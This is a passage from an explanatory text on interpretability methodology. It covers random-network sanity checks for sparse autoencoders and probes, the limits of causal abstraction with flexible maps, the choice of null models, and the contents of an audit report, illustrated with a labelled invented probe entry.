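In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B alongside three restricted kinds. The first kept its decoder directions at their random starting values, and the second kept its encoder at random values. In the third, called "soft-frozen", training could move each decoder direction only a limited distance from its random start.

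| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |

In the editing test, researchers change latents to alter one fact while leaving others intact. For example, they try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others.

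The similar scores show that a high score does not prove that the SAE has found the model's own concepts. This is not evidence that Gemma's abilities come from its architecture, because Gemma was fully trained in every case.

The restricted SAEs are also less random than the comparison suggests. The near-matches come mainly from the soft-frozen version, in which each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A direction can therefore turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still bring the soft-frozen SAE's directions much closer to useful ones than chance would.

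With a fully frozen decoder or encoder, explained variance falls to about 0.6 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.63, so training the directions helps with these tasks. It makes little difference in the probing test, where at one setting the SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

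They also tested SAEs on artificial data in which each data point was a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An auditor looking for a rare dangerous behaviour should therefore not take good reconstruction as a sign that the SAE would have found it.

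### Causal abstraction and unrestricted maps

Probes and SAEs describe what a network's states contain, but the network may not use that information. Researchers who study causal abstraction therefore change the states and check whether the output changes as it would if the network implemented a proposed algorithm.

The sentence "Ines and Tom met at the station, and Ines gave a ticket to" should continue with "Tom". An algorithm could first record whether the giver was named first or second, then output the other name. In "Lea and Omar met at the station, and Omar gave a ticket to", the recorded value is "second". If we copy that value into the algorithm while it processes the first sentence, it should answer "Ines".

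To do the same in the network, researchers choose a map φ that rearranges an internal state into parts and assign one part to the recorded value. They apply φ to the states for both sentences, replace that part in the first with its counterpart from the second, apply the inverse of φ, and run the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the altered algorithm. Researchers train φ to maximise this share, so φ is a trained part, just as a readout or an adapter is.

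*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map φ can be any reversible function, it can match almost any network to any algorithm for the task with perfect accuracy. The main conditions are that different inputs lead to different internal states, that every output is reachable from each layer, and that the network solves the task. An unrestricted φ can identify the input from the internal state, compute what the algorithm would have recorded, and make the later layers produce the required answer, so φ itself carries out the algorithm. The claim that a random core has "already implemented" a function up to a choice of encoding has the same problem.

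The theorem does not cover random networks, because they do not solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues showed by experiment that the problem extends to them. In one task, a small network had to answer yes if two pairs of vectors were both matching or both mismatched, and no otherwise. With the most flexible map, intervention accuracy was above 80% before any training. On sentences about giving, flexible maps reached almost 100% with random Pythia models of every size tested, and with partly trained versions of a 410-million-weight model that had not yet learned the task.

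In practice, though, flexible maps sometimes failed. Accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first input, probably because the maps were too small. On the sentences, the maps also failed when the test used names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that they had learned facts about particular names.

The test becomes informative again when the maps must be linear. The linear maps in these experiments only rotate the state, so they cannot compute the recorded value themselves. Accuracy can then be high only if the network holds that value along fixed directions and uses it in later layers. With linear maps, accuracy on the sentence task rose roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

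But a linear map may miss information that some networks represent in ways no rotation can isolate. It also has many adjustable numbers, about 524,000 for a rotation of 1,024 dimensions, the width of the 410-million-weight model. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps too may add some of the solution. The researchers know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Testing on new names and running the same map on a random network are at least practical checks.

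### Findings that are true of a random network

All these tests face the objection that a random network does compute something, so a positive finding on one need not be a mistake. Heap and colleagues raise this objection themselves and suggest that SAEs may faithfully describe a simple computation that random layers perform. Zhong and Andreas's random transformers also contained interpretable attention patterns and circular arrangements of numbers after training had adjusted the vectors around the core.

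The objection is right, but it doesn't invalidate the test. If a probe finds parts of speech in a random network, the information is there, because the token vectors carry it through the random layers. Finding the same information in a trained network therefore doesn't show that the network computed it. For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the improvement over random networks as the quantity of interest, and cautions that layers with no improvement may still contain the information.

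Whether an auditor needs a probe's full score or its improvement over a random network depends on the claim. A developer who wants a probe to flag dangerous requests cares how many it catches, wherever its information comes from. But if the probe works equally well on a random network, it probably responds to particular words, and users could evade it by rephrasing. Only the improvement is evidence that the model has learned a concept of danger.

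Equal scores do not prove that two networks do the same thing. In Heap and colleagues' work, single-word detectors and more abstract latents received similar scores. An auditor who compares only averages may dismiss a real learned feature, so it is better to inspect a sample of individual findings from the trained and random networks.

### Choosing a suitable null model

A finding that disappears in a random network depends on some kind of training, but not necessarily on training for the capability under study. To address this, *PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) compared each of its small networks, which learn to satisfy equations from physics, with two kinds of null model: untrained networks and networks trained on other equations.

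Patil and colleagues trained a network on the Burgers equation, which describes how shock waves form and spread out. A linear probe on the network's last layer explained 66% of the variation in the term that describes spreading. Among networks not trained on this equation, 95% stayed below 8%. Before training further networks, Patil and colleagues predicted that the pattern would hold for three new equations, and it did. In one of these tests, the corresponding figures were 99% and 15%. These comparisons are much stronger evidence of learned computation than a high probe score alone.

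Instead of comparing against other networks, researchers often shuffle the values of the property they are probing for. This shortcut fails when the real values vary smoothly over space and time, because the output of almost any network in such problems is smooth too, while shuffled values are jagged. Every smooth property therefore passes the shuffle test easily, whether or not training had anything to do with it.

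Most of the equations had only 20 null networks each, of which five were untrained. The 95th percentile of 20 values is close to the second-highest, so the threshold depends heavily on one or two networks. This hardly matters for the Burgers equation, where the margin is large, but it could change the result where the margin is smaller.

A random network is a poor comparison for claims about fine-tuning, because the model was already trained before fine-tuning began. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) instead compares the changes from fine-tuning with the variation between runs that differ only in random seed. It also warns against using the seed variation of one training method to judge another, since the amount of noise may differ between methods.

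Some null models cannot test certain claims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends random rotations of the internal state as an option that takes little compute. They suit claims about individual neurons, because a rotation mixes neurons together. But a linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights can reach the same accuracy after a rotation if its weights are rotated too, so this null would wrongly suggest that the probe had found nothing.

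Comparing a network with random ones cannot show that an explanation is the only one. The same paper gives the example of a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units A and B, then outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Someone who keeps A and switches off B gets the right output and may conclude that A is responsible for it, but keeping only B would also give the right output. Setting either unit to 1 when X is 0 changes the output, which shows that both units matter. If an auditor found only A and the developer removed it at the auditor's request, B would still produce the same behaviour.

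### What an audit report should show

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state what they are explaining, which explanations they allowed, how well the best one fits, how uncertain it is, and which null models they tried. An audit should also list the scores on those null models beside each finding. The invented entry below is for a linear probe that detects requests for help with tax fraud in a model of width 4,096.

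| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Layer 20 distinguishes these requests from other questions about tax |
| Kind of claim | The information is present; no test of whether the model uses it |
| Trained part | Linear probe with 4,097 numbers, fitted to 2,000 labelled requests |
| Accuracy on new requests | 94% |
| Same probe with shuffled labels | 51% |
| Word counts without any network | 85% |
| Random core with trained token vectors, 100 draws | 86% on average, 88% at most |
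| Same model before post-training | 93% |
| Accuracy on reworded requests | 90% |

None of the 100 random cores reached 94%, so p is about 0.01. The trained core adds 8 points to the score random layers achieve, and post-training accounts for at most one of those points. A reader who saw only the 94% would probably credit the model with far more than 8 points.

As with capability scores, the entry should also describe how the auditor drew and scaled the random weights. If the auditor tried several layers or probes and reported the best, they should do the same for the random networks. For an SAE, the report should also state how many different tokens activate the latents and how an SAE with frozen random directions performs. For a causal claim, it should state the kind of map, its size, and its accuracy on inputs unlike those used to fit it.

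Most of this work takes little compute for probes, because the auditor only has to run text through each random network and fit a small classifier. SAEs take more, since each random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor to train each SAE on Gemma-2-2B, so 100 random draws would take about 50 days on that processor. An auditor of a much larger model may manage only a few draws, and the report should then list every score instead of a p-value.
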